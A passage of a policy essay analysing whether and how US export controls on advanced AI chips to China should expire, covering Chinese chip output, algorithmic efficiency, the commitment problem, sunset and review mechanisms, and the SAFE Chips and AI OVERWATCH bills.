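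A third possibility is to lift the control in exchange for verified commitments, as the nuclear deal did with sanctions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes slowing the development of the most capable AI models, with a last step in which democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei has long supported chip controls, and he presents coordination as a way to reduce danger, not as a condition for lifting them. But a government that adopted his plan would have to offer China something for accepting limits, and access to chips is an obvious candidate.

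Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and longtime chief executive, argues that continued sales to China preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a similar reason for the H200 rule of January 2026, which he said would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) reports that these exports face a 25% tariff and are capped at half the processing power shipped to American customers. Nvidia told The Wire China that the Biden controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". On this view, the United States should lift the control because it harms American interests, regardless of how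 China behaves.

These people also disagree about what the control is for. The Biden administration consistently said it wanted to hinder China's military modernisation. Dean Ball, a lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, called that "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and said the real aim was economic competition. Verified conduct by China could in principle satisfy the aim of keeping chips from its military, but not the aim of staying ahead commercially, because the control would still serve that aim even if China competed lawfully.

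### China's chips are still far behind

Gina Raimondo, who enforced the chip controls as Biden's Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". If she was right, the controls will lose their value with or without an end date, and Washington should trade them away while they are still worth something.

Figures on Chinese chip production don't support her so far. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with as much processing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The H100 dates from 2022 and has the same processing power as the H200 but less memory. Nvidia's output for the year comes to about 23 million H100s by the same measure. Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% anywhere in Epoch AI's range.

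Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the older 910C. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200. The Institute for Progress's comparison from December 2025 implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C, Huawei's best chip at that time. Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies, while Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. A large die is more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank its dies to get more usable chips out of SMIC's less mature process.

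Memory limits Huawei's output more than chip fabrication does. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck. But SMIC is still slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips.

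In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. But Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should shrink much sooner, from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Chinese memory production therefore gives drafters a better indication than Huawei's announcements of when the hardware case for controls might weaken.

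### The same result needs fewer chips each year

The control weakens faster when measured by what a given number of chips can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. Within families of models that shared a training recipe but differed in size, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. Leading models were also gaining 0.297 units a year beyond what extra computation explained. A developer would need exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, times as much computation to get that gain from computation alone, so the computation needed to reach a given capability falls roughly sixfold a year.

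The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, and across them the annual reduction ranges from none to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold.

In 100 days, about 29,000 H200s running at 40% of their peak speed could train a model that needs 10^26 operations. The table shows how many H200s it would take to match the result in later years.

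| Years later | H200s needed if computation falls threefold a year | H200s needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 810 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 140 |

BIS's remote-access rule applies above about 758 H200s per customer. At the sixfold rate, a customer could almost match the original model within that limit after two years, and could easily match it after three. A threshold written as a fixed amount of processing power therefore loosens every year without anyone amending it.

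The starting figure of 10^26 is realistic. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models might have used more.

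### Why chips still matter for research

Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Both claims can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. A lab with few chips can reproduce last year's result with little compute and still struggle to discover further improvements.

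Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In the model, a lab with the same labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35% of the rival's speed, and a lab with a hundredth of the compute at about 13%. Such gaps are plausible. According to FDD Action, Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leads, said American compute might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours". The model counts AI systems that do research as labour, and they run on chips too, so a chip shortage reduces both labour and compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, and it leaves out what a follower can learn from the leader's published work.

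### A gap of about three months between models

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind proprietary models, though one might expect a gap of years if chips matter this much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that combines many tests. Kimi scored 337, which a publicly available proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The leader on 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of task a model can complete, and puts open models from all countries about 4.4 months behind closed ones.

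This is the best evidence that the controls have achieved little, but it is weaker than it looks. Raschka points out that American companies may have had stronger models in private. Chinese developers also trained partly on American chips. FDD Action notes that DeepSeek relied on older Nvidia chips or on rentals abroad, so the narrow gap partly reflects access that the controls failed to block. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, so the lag between models depends on much besides export controls. The lag also doesn't measure how many users a country can serve at once, which depends directly on its supply of chips.

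Whether the control loses value therefore depends on its purpose. If the aim is to deny China a particular capability, such as a model that can find software flaws at a given rate, the control works for perhaps two or three years before the capability becomes cheap. It has lost little value since 2022 as a way to preserve an American lead in total computing power, and Epoch AI's forecasts suggest it will remain effective for that purpose for several more years.

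### What Beijing will pay for

Iran cared enough about lifting the arms embargo to demand it in the last days of the Vienna talks. China has been less eager to buy the chips already on offer. The United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip, before barring it altogether.

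China has received the H200 more warmly, but still cautiously. In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that the total could be below 200,000 and that each company had to state how many it wanted and why. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing aimed to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while staying focused on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the US licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

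By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report summarised in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). Those chips have about two-thirds as much processing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026.

Beijing may be holding the H200s back to protect Huawei, to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, or to look indifferent before a negotiation. Whatever the reason, the delay hurts China, since Huawei can't meet demand and Chinese companies want the chips. A university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. But Beijing can let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong whenever it likes. China would evidently accept relief, but its government doesn't act as if it would make large concessions to get the H200.

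China may want other concessions more. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. The request would fit Epoch AI's finding that memory is what limits Huawei. Easing those controls would be a riskier concession for the United States, because memory would help China build its own chips and need fewer American ones.

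These purchases also bear on Huang's argument. If selling chips kept China dependent, Nvidia's sales should have slowed Huawei or persuaded Beijing to pursue self-sufficiency less urgently. Instead, Huang has said that Nvidia's share in China has "dropped to zero", and Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia can fairly reply that the controls gave Huawei this market. But Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity rather than customers, so for now more American chips would add to China's total supply without taking much business from Huawei. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy in the White House under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that such sales are "a bridge" between China's short-term constraints and its goal of self-reliance.

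China has made a concession to get an export control lifted at least once. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, the metals that many motors and electronic parts need. It lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to resume some rare-earth sales. Either side could reverse the exchange within days, and China did not have to promise anything about how it would use AI. China also learned that withholding minerals can get a control removed.

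The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 followed the same pattern. Both governments had suspended some export controls under a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes a China specialist who thought the main issue was the conditions for extending the truce. China's commerce ministry had expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the new chip rule two days earlier. At the meeting, Trump praised progress on trade and said he would ask Xi to buy more from American farmers. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and could help build trust. Earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, which falls well short of a verifiable limit.

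China's reluctance is consistent with Daniel Drezner's argument in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). He argued that governments are quickest to sanction their rivals, but that rivals concede the least because they expect further conflict and fear that any concession will weaken them in the next dispute.

### The commitment problem

Even if China wanted relief and was willing to accept limits on its use of AI, the two governments could still fail to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that two states may both prefer a bargain to a conflict but fail to reach one, because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and no court can enforce it. He called this a commitment problem.

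On the American side, relief promised for later may never come. BIS can change its licensing policy without public comment, as it did for the H200, and a new president or Congress can reverse what its predecessor agreed to. Beijing has seen the United States leave the Iran deal and reverse its H20 policy within months. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that Washington withdraws its offer, relief due in five years has a 33% chance of arriving. China would therefore give less in return for it.

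China's promise to comply later is worth little once the chips have arrived, because the United States cannot repossess them. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the US government, estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. After a sale on that scale, China would have less reason to keep its promises and more power to demand better terms. Fearon discussed a similar problem when two states bargain over strategic territory. The territory strengthens whichever state receives it, so the other hesitates to give up any of it, even when a compromise would suit both.

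Chips are in some ways easier to bargain over than territory because they come in small units and become outdated. Nvidia claims that its newest design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the one before, so a buyer that wants to keep up has to keep buying. The United States could sell a small batch, check how China used it and then sell the next. Each side would risk only one batch at a time, and neither would have to trust a promise about the distant future.

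But this works only while China wants the next batch, and 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong suggest it doesn't always. Some benefits of a batch also outlast the hardware, because a model trained on the chips can be copied and kept for as long as it is useful. Saif Khan, who helped design the Biden controls, adds that buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so a series of small sales needs a limit on the total.

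In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when doing so would save money, because the inspections that reassure the other side also show it where to strike. In their account, an agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to detect cheating without seeing enough to gain a military advantage. Their main example is Iraq in the 1990s, where Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspections would help the United States attack it.

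The nuclear deal was relatively easy to verify because inspectors could count centrifuges at Natanz without learning much about the rest of Iran's defences. An inspector who wants to know what a data centre is computing may have to examine the models, their training data or the methods behind them, all of which each country wants to keep secret from the other. Verifying where chips are located would reveal less than verifying what they are doing, so both sides are more likely to accept an agreement on location.

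### Circumstances that favour each answer

Selling AI chips to China makes sense when Chinese chipmakers can produce more than they can sell, because American competition would then take orders from Huawei and leave it less money to develop its next generation of chips. That could happen around 2028 to 2030 if Chinese memory production grows as planned, but for now Huawei cannot keep up with its orders. Huang's case also assumes that the Chinese government is content to stay dependent on American chips, and Beijing has shown that it is not.

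An exchange of chips for verified commitments depends on more conditions. China has to want the chips enough to accept limits on its conduct, inspectors need a way to verify compliance without exposing either side's secrets, and the chips have to arrive in instalments small enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. As of December 2026, Washington controls only the last of these. The others could change quickly if a serious AI accident frightened both governments, since each would then want limits for its own sake and chips would no longer have to be the only incentive. A drafter can allow for that possibility by stating which conduct would earn relief, even if no one expects to see it soon.

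Indefinite restriction suits a government that wants the largest possible lead and sees no Chinese concession worth easing the controls for. The hardware figures support this policy for the next few years. It promises China nothing, which avoids the commitment problem but also gives China no incentive to behave differently. The controls become outdated unless someone keeps revising the thresholds, because an amount of computing power that is harmless one year may be enough to train a dangerous model two years later.

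A fixed term with a review is the best choice when the facts are changing quickly and the two sides don't trust each other, as in late 2026. It requires nothing from Beijing, and it makes officials revisit estimates that are too uncertain to support a permanent rule, such as a rate of algorithmic progress between zero and fiftyfold a year. Two years would be a reasonable term, since if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the chips needed for a given result fall by a factor of 36 in that time. The main danger is that deadlock could let the control lapse while China is still far behind in chips. Washington would then get nothing in return for a concession it might later have traded.

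## Choosing the date, the condition and who must act

A two-year term sets when officials must review a chip control. If they then fail to agree, the default at expiry decides the outcome, so a drafter should choose that default before arguing about the length of the term.

### The reverse veto

David Caron, an American professor of international law, described the UN's version of this problem, the reverse veto, in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). Any permanent member can block the ending of an open-ended sanction, and so hold every other country to it long after most Council members have changed their minds.

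Iraq became the standard example. The Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, and in April 1991 it promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. In November 1997 President Clinton said the sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts", meaning Saddam Hussein. The resolution did not require Iraq to change its leader, but the United States could impose that condition in practice by blocking relief until Saddam was gone. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions but could not. The Council lifted the trade ban in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed Saddam.

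When a restriction has an end date, inaction favours those who want it lifted. In May 2000 the Security Council placed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. It let the embargo expire a year later, after they had signed a peace agreement. Had the war continued, a single permanent member could have ended the embargo on the same day by vetoing an extension, as Russia and China were able to do over Iran in 2020.

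Caron suggested getting around the reverse veto by agreeing, in the original resolution, on an easier vote for ending the measure. Snapback applies a similar idea to restoring a measure.

### Who holds that power in Washington

When a chip control exists only as a BIS regulation, BIS, acting for the president, can keep, change or drop it, usually without anyone else's consent. If the rule has an end date, BIS can change that date by publishing another notice. The date may force officials to publish their reasons, but it doesn't give anyone outside the executive branch power over the rule.

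Congress can change who must act by writing the control into law. A statutory ban with no end date stays until another law repeals it, which takes a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Forty-one senators can therefore block a repeal. If the statute has an end date, 41 senators can let the ban expire by blocking an extension, and the president can do so by vetoing one. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

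To block an individual licence, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. It can't reserve a simpler power for itself, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one chamber cancel an executive decision.

Congress can still decide in advance what happens if it does not act. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs agreements to share civilian nuclear technology, sets two defaults. If the partner country accepts nine non-proliferation conditions, the agreement takes effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution against it. If the president exempts the partner from any of the nine, the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution in favour. India's 2008 agreement needed such a resolution because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. A chip law could likewise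 let sales go ahead by default only when the buyer met a stated standard.

### The SAFE Chips Act

Six senators, three from each party, introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary a duty, with no end date, to require a licence for advanced data-centre chips bound for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or for companies headquartered there, and then to "deny any application for such a license". This is stricter than the usual description of the bill as a 30-month ban on selling China the best chips.

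After 30 months, the Secretary could change the technical limits that define an advanced chip, if a majority of the End-User Review Committee agreed. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury sit on that committee. The Secretary would also have to brief two congressional committees 30 days beforehand on how the change would affect Chinese AI companies and China's military, and on how the United States would keep its advantage in computing.

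If nobody acted in month 30, the ban would continue. The executive would regain discretion over the definition, but not over licences. It could not reward one Chinese customer's good conduct with a licence for H200s. It would have to take the H200 out of the statutory ban for all four countries at once, and then use BIS's ordinary licensing to treat buyers differently. The bill is therefore poorly suited to any deal in which relief depends on a particular party's verified conduct.

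The sponsors left one chip on sale, Nvidia's H20. It moves about 4,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory and 900 to other chips. The bill's limits are 4,100 and 1,100, with a combined limit of 5,000, so the H20 narrowly passes each test. Limits this precise are easy to apply on the day of enactment but go out of date quickly, which is presumably why the sponsors let Commerce eventually revise them.

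The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three other chip bills to this year's defence bill, but not this one. Three of its sponsors (Ricketts, Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen) have since backed one of those three bills.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

That bill would require BIS to refuse every licence to sell China and other "countries of concern" a data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The limit falls between Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, and its Blackwell-generation B200, at about 36,000. BIS would also have to refuse licences for any data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which would stop Nvidia from selling those countries a new chip designed to fit just under the higher limit. Older chips such as the H200 could still go to China, but only after BIS had sent Congress the application and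 a set of certifications and waited 30 days.

Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) described the first part as a ban on Blackwell sales for at least two years. In the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced on 30 April, the 24-month period applies only to the rule that BIS may not change the technical limits, and the duty to refuse has no end date. The number in the SAFE Chips Act is similarly narrow.

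The 24 months would start when the Commerce Secretary gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for keeping the American lead, rather than on enactment. The version that Representative Brian Mast offered for the House defence bill in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets no deadline for the strategy but gives Commerce a reason to deliver it quickly. Until 14 days after the strategy arrived, BIS would have to refuse every licence application for the H200 and similar chips within one business day of receiving it, and enactment would cancel existing licences for those chips.

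This default is well designed because an administration that wants to sell H200s has to produce the report first, and deadlock in Congress can't remove that requirement. But the condition is a document that Commerce writes, so China could do nothing to meet it.

If the president signed the June text on 31 December 2026 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 31 March 2027, H200 licensing could resume on 14 April 2027. The technical limits would stay fixed until 31 March 2029, ten weeks after the next president takes office. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) objects that a ban due for revision just as an administration leaves "telegraphs distrust and invites resistance".

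The Senate shortened the term. The version in its defence bill extends the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). If that term started at the end of December 2026, it would end in June 2028, while President Trump was still in office. A six-month difference could therefore decide which president chooses whether China gets Blackwell chips. If the duty to refuse then lapsed, the sales would still need a licence under BIS's own rules, and the president's appointees would again decide whether to grant it.

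### Thirty days to stop a sale

Congress borrowed the review of H200 sales from the law on weapons exports. That law has given Congress notice of major arms sales since the 1970s, and a sale goes ahead unless Congress blocks it by joint resolution. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, counts about 300 attempts to do so. None has stopped a sale, because the president can veto the resolution and needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

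The chip version would be weaker still. Senators who oppose an arms sale can force a vote on it because the weapons law gives such resolutions priority in the Senate. Mast's text has no such provision, so the majority leader could delay a resolution until the 30 days ran out.

Khawam argues that informal review has always mattered more than the formal vote. The State Department tells the committees about a planned arms sale weeks before the official notice, and it usually holds back if a senior member objects. This custom works because both branches want to avoid a public fight. It might not develop for chips, since the bill's purpose is to restrain an administration that disagrees with it. In February 2025, the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a committee's objection.

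Khawam would nonetheless prefer the review procedure for all chips, including the best ones. He argues that a statutory ban survives through inertia after the reasons for it have gone, whereas a review can adapt, and the one for arms sales has lasted 50 years. He is right about inertia, as Russia's experience with an American trade law, described below, shows. But wrongly approving a sale is a more serious mistake than wrongly refusing one. BIS can approve a refused sale a few months later, at some cost to Nvidia, but it can't get chips back from China once they are sold. Sales of the most powerful chips should therefore stay blocked if no one acts.

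### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. Mast, the committee's chairman, presented it as an extension of Congress's role in arms sales (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*). In July its supporters in the Senate attached it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

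Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. He agreed on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this his first signal of support. The agreed version would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, keep the 30-day review and add language on remote access. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the final bill.

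The chip measures could still be dropped from the defence bill. A year earlier the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators removed it from the defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But the defence bill is hard to veto. Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that this time he may have to bargain.

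### The Affiliates Rule, where relief expires

BIS has also used the opposite default, in which relief runs out and the restriction returns. Its Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce a month later, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. The rule would return at the end of that year unless BIS acted.

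BIS filed an extension on 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was due to end. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) took effect on 9 November and moved the end to 10 January 2027. China announced matching extensions the same day. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists them:

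- export-control waivers for certain critical minerals and related technologies;
- the suspension of measures against 11 American companies on China's "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list;
- the suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods, though a 10% tariff stayed in place;
- the suspension of port fees on ships linked to the United States, of an investigation into shipping supply chains, and of sanctions on five US-linked units of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean.

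China barred exports of dual-use goods to the 16 companies in April 2025. During the suspension, exporters may apply for licences to supply these companies, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

This arrangement eases the commitment problem that makes longer bargains with China difficult. The two governments' concessions expire at about the same time, so neither has to trust a promise that runs for more than two months. A government that feels cheated can wait for its concessions to expire, without having to win a vote or write a new rule.

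The same design could suit chip sales in small batches, with permission to sell lapsing unless BIS renewed it after checking the previous batch.

Short suspensions also cause problems. Companies have to keep checking who owns their customers in case the rule returns in January. The deadlines also encourage bargaining over whatever the two governments are negotiating at the time. After a September summit, both governments proposed $60 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts, and Bessent said two more months would allow "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". Neither government tied its renewal to a finding about diversion or the affiliates' behaviour. In its notice, BIS gave no reason for the extension and did not mention China.

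The notice also contains a small drafting mistake. BIS extended the suspension "through" 10 January in the summary but "until" 10 January in the section on dates, so an exporter with a shipment that day can't tell whether the rule applies. China's cabinet avoided this ambiguity in its tariff suspension by specifying a time, 1.01 pm. 10 January 2027 is also a Sunday, when the Federal Register is not published, so BIS would normally have to publish any further extension by the Friday before.

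### Annual expiry under the 1979 Act

American export controls once had a general sunset clause. Under section 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, any control imposed for foreign policy reasons expired on 31 December 1979 or one year after it began, whichever came later, unless the president extended it, for up to a year at a time. The president first had to consider whether the control was likely to achieve its purpose, what it cost American exporters and whether the government could enforce it, and had to report to Congress.

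The Commerce Department came to meet the annual expiry by renewing the main controls together every January in a single report, and it kept doing so after the Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001. Congress had given the power of renewal to the branch that wrote the controls, so the deadline produced paperwork but seldom changed policy. The process still had some value, because Commerce asked exporters each year what the controls were costing them and had to explain publicly why it was keeping the controls. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) dropped the annual expiry in 2018.

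The clause also had a large gap, because controls imposed for national security did not expire. An administration could avoid the deadline by citing national security instead of foreign policy. BIS controls advanced AI chips mainly for "regional stability", which it used to treat as a foreign-policy reason. Under the 1979 rules, it would probably have had to renew the chip controls every year since 2022, and given the record, it would almost certainly have done so.

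### How computer limits rose in the 1990s

A control can also fade without an end date if officials keep raising the limit at which it applies. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers to China, Russia, India and a group of other countries. It measured their speed in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Exporters needed an individual licence to sell computers above the following limits to civilian buyers in these countries.

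| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, equivalent to doubling every 15 months. But it did not change for three and a half years, and then Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush raised it five times in 30 months. By 1999 ordinary computers had reached the limit. That year Apple ran a television advertisement in which it showed tanks around its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon.

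Congress had tried to slow this down. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. It also made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising that threshold. At the pace of the time, computers became about a third more powerful during the wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

In December of that year its own audit office published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The auditors found that buyers could link several uncontrolled computers to get the power of a controlled one, so a limit on each machine no longer achieved much. AI developers now link thousands of chips in the same way.

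This history explains why the sponsors of both chip bills locked the technical limits. An administration that can raise the limits whenever it likes doesn't need to repeal the ban. But in 2002, a locked limit would have kept American companies from selling computers that any shop in Europe stocked.

### A limit that moves by formula

A moving limit, or rolling technical threshold, tries to avoid both faults by replacing the fixed number with a formula. The simplest version sets the limit for sales to China as a share of the power of the best American chip:

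limit = share × TPP of the reference chip

If the reference chip is the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, and the share is one half, the limit is 18,000, and Nvidia may sell the H200 to China but not the B200. The TPP of Nvidia's best chips grew roughly 50% a year between the H100 and the B200, which came out about two years apart. If that growth continued, two years later the reference would be 81,000 and the limit 40,500, so Nvidia could sell the B200 to China.

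A drafter can also start from the lag China should face and work out the share:

share = 1 / (annual growth)^(years of lag)

With annual growth by a factor of 1.5, a share of one half gives a lag of about 1.7 years. A three-year lag requires a share of 1 / 1.5³, or about 0.30, which would put today's limit at a TPP of roughly 10,700. That would exclude the H200. It also falls between the TPPs of Huawei's last two chips, about 8,000 and 12,000, so China would gain little computing power per chip from it.

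Such a formula needs no votes and lets everyone know in advance what will become legal and roughly when. But someone has to choose the reference chip, and Nvidia could raise the limit for China by launching a new product. TPP makes that easier, because BIS counts whichever number format gives the highest result. A chip that was faster only with very short numbers would raise the limit for all purposes. If the limit had instead been pegged to China's best chip, it would have fallen by a third when Huawei moved to a smaller chip to get more of them out of its factories, just as Chinese production was growing.

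The larger difficulty is that a limit pegged to the American frontier keeps China a constant distance behind but doesn't keep any particular capability out of its reach. That would require lowering the limit over time, because available estimates suggest that the computing power needed for a given result drops by a factor of three to six each year. To block the same results two years from now, BIS would have to lower its remote-access threshold from about 758 H200s to about 84 at the slower rate or 21 at the faster one. Many university laboratories would exceed that. A drafter who wants a moving limit therefore has to choose between preserving a lead, which requires raising the limit, and denying a capability, which requires lowering it.

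The rule that opened H200 sales in January 2026 already has a moving limit on quantity. It caps shipments of each chip to China at half of that chip's American sales, which Khawam puts at nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. As American customers move to newer chips, the H200 cap should stop growing without further decision by BIS.

### Adding a condition to the date

None of these dates or formulas depends on how China behaves. A condition would, but it needs its own default in case nobody acts once it is met. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. After the Soviet collapse Russia let people leave, and in 1994 President Clinton found that it fully complied. Congress didn't release Russia from the amendment until December 2012. Until then, Russia traded on normal terms only because presidents kept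 repeating the finding.

The Iran clause set both a date and a condition, and ended the arms restrictions on whichever came first. Guaranteeing an end makes the promise to lift restrictions believable, but it gives the target little incentive to comply, because compliance only brings the end forward. If a chip control ran for two years and inspectors needed 18 months to confirm compliance, China would get the chips only six months sooner by complying than by refusing.

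Requiring both the date and the condition makes all relief depend on conduct and gives the restricting government a minimum period in which it need not consider lifting the control. But if the certifier can't or won't make a finding, the control continues indefinitely, and a restricted government that expects this has no reason to comply.

For the most powerful chips, this second form is still the better choice, because a mistaken lapse can't be undone. It needs a deadline for the certifier and an automatic vote if the certifier misses it. For chips about as good as Huawei's own, a plain date is enough, since a lapse would give China little it can't already make.

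| Trigger | If nobody acts | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The restriction lapses, unless the text makes it continue | It is certain, and nobody has to judge conduct | It ends despite bad conduct, or officials renew it by habit |
| Condition | The restriction continues | Relief has to be earned | Whoever must lift it adds new demands or never gets round to it |
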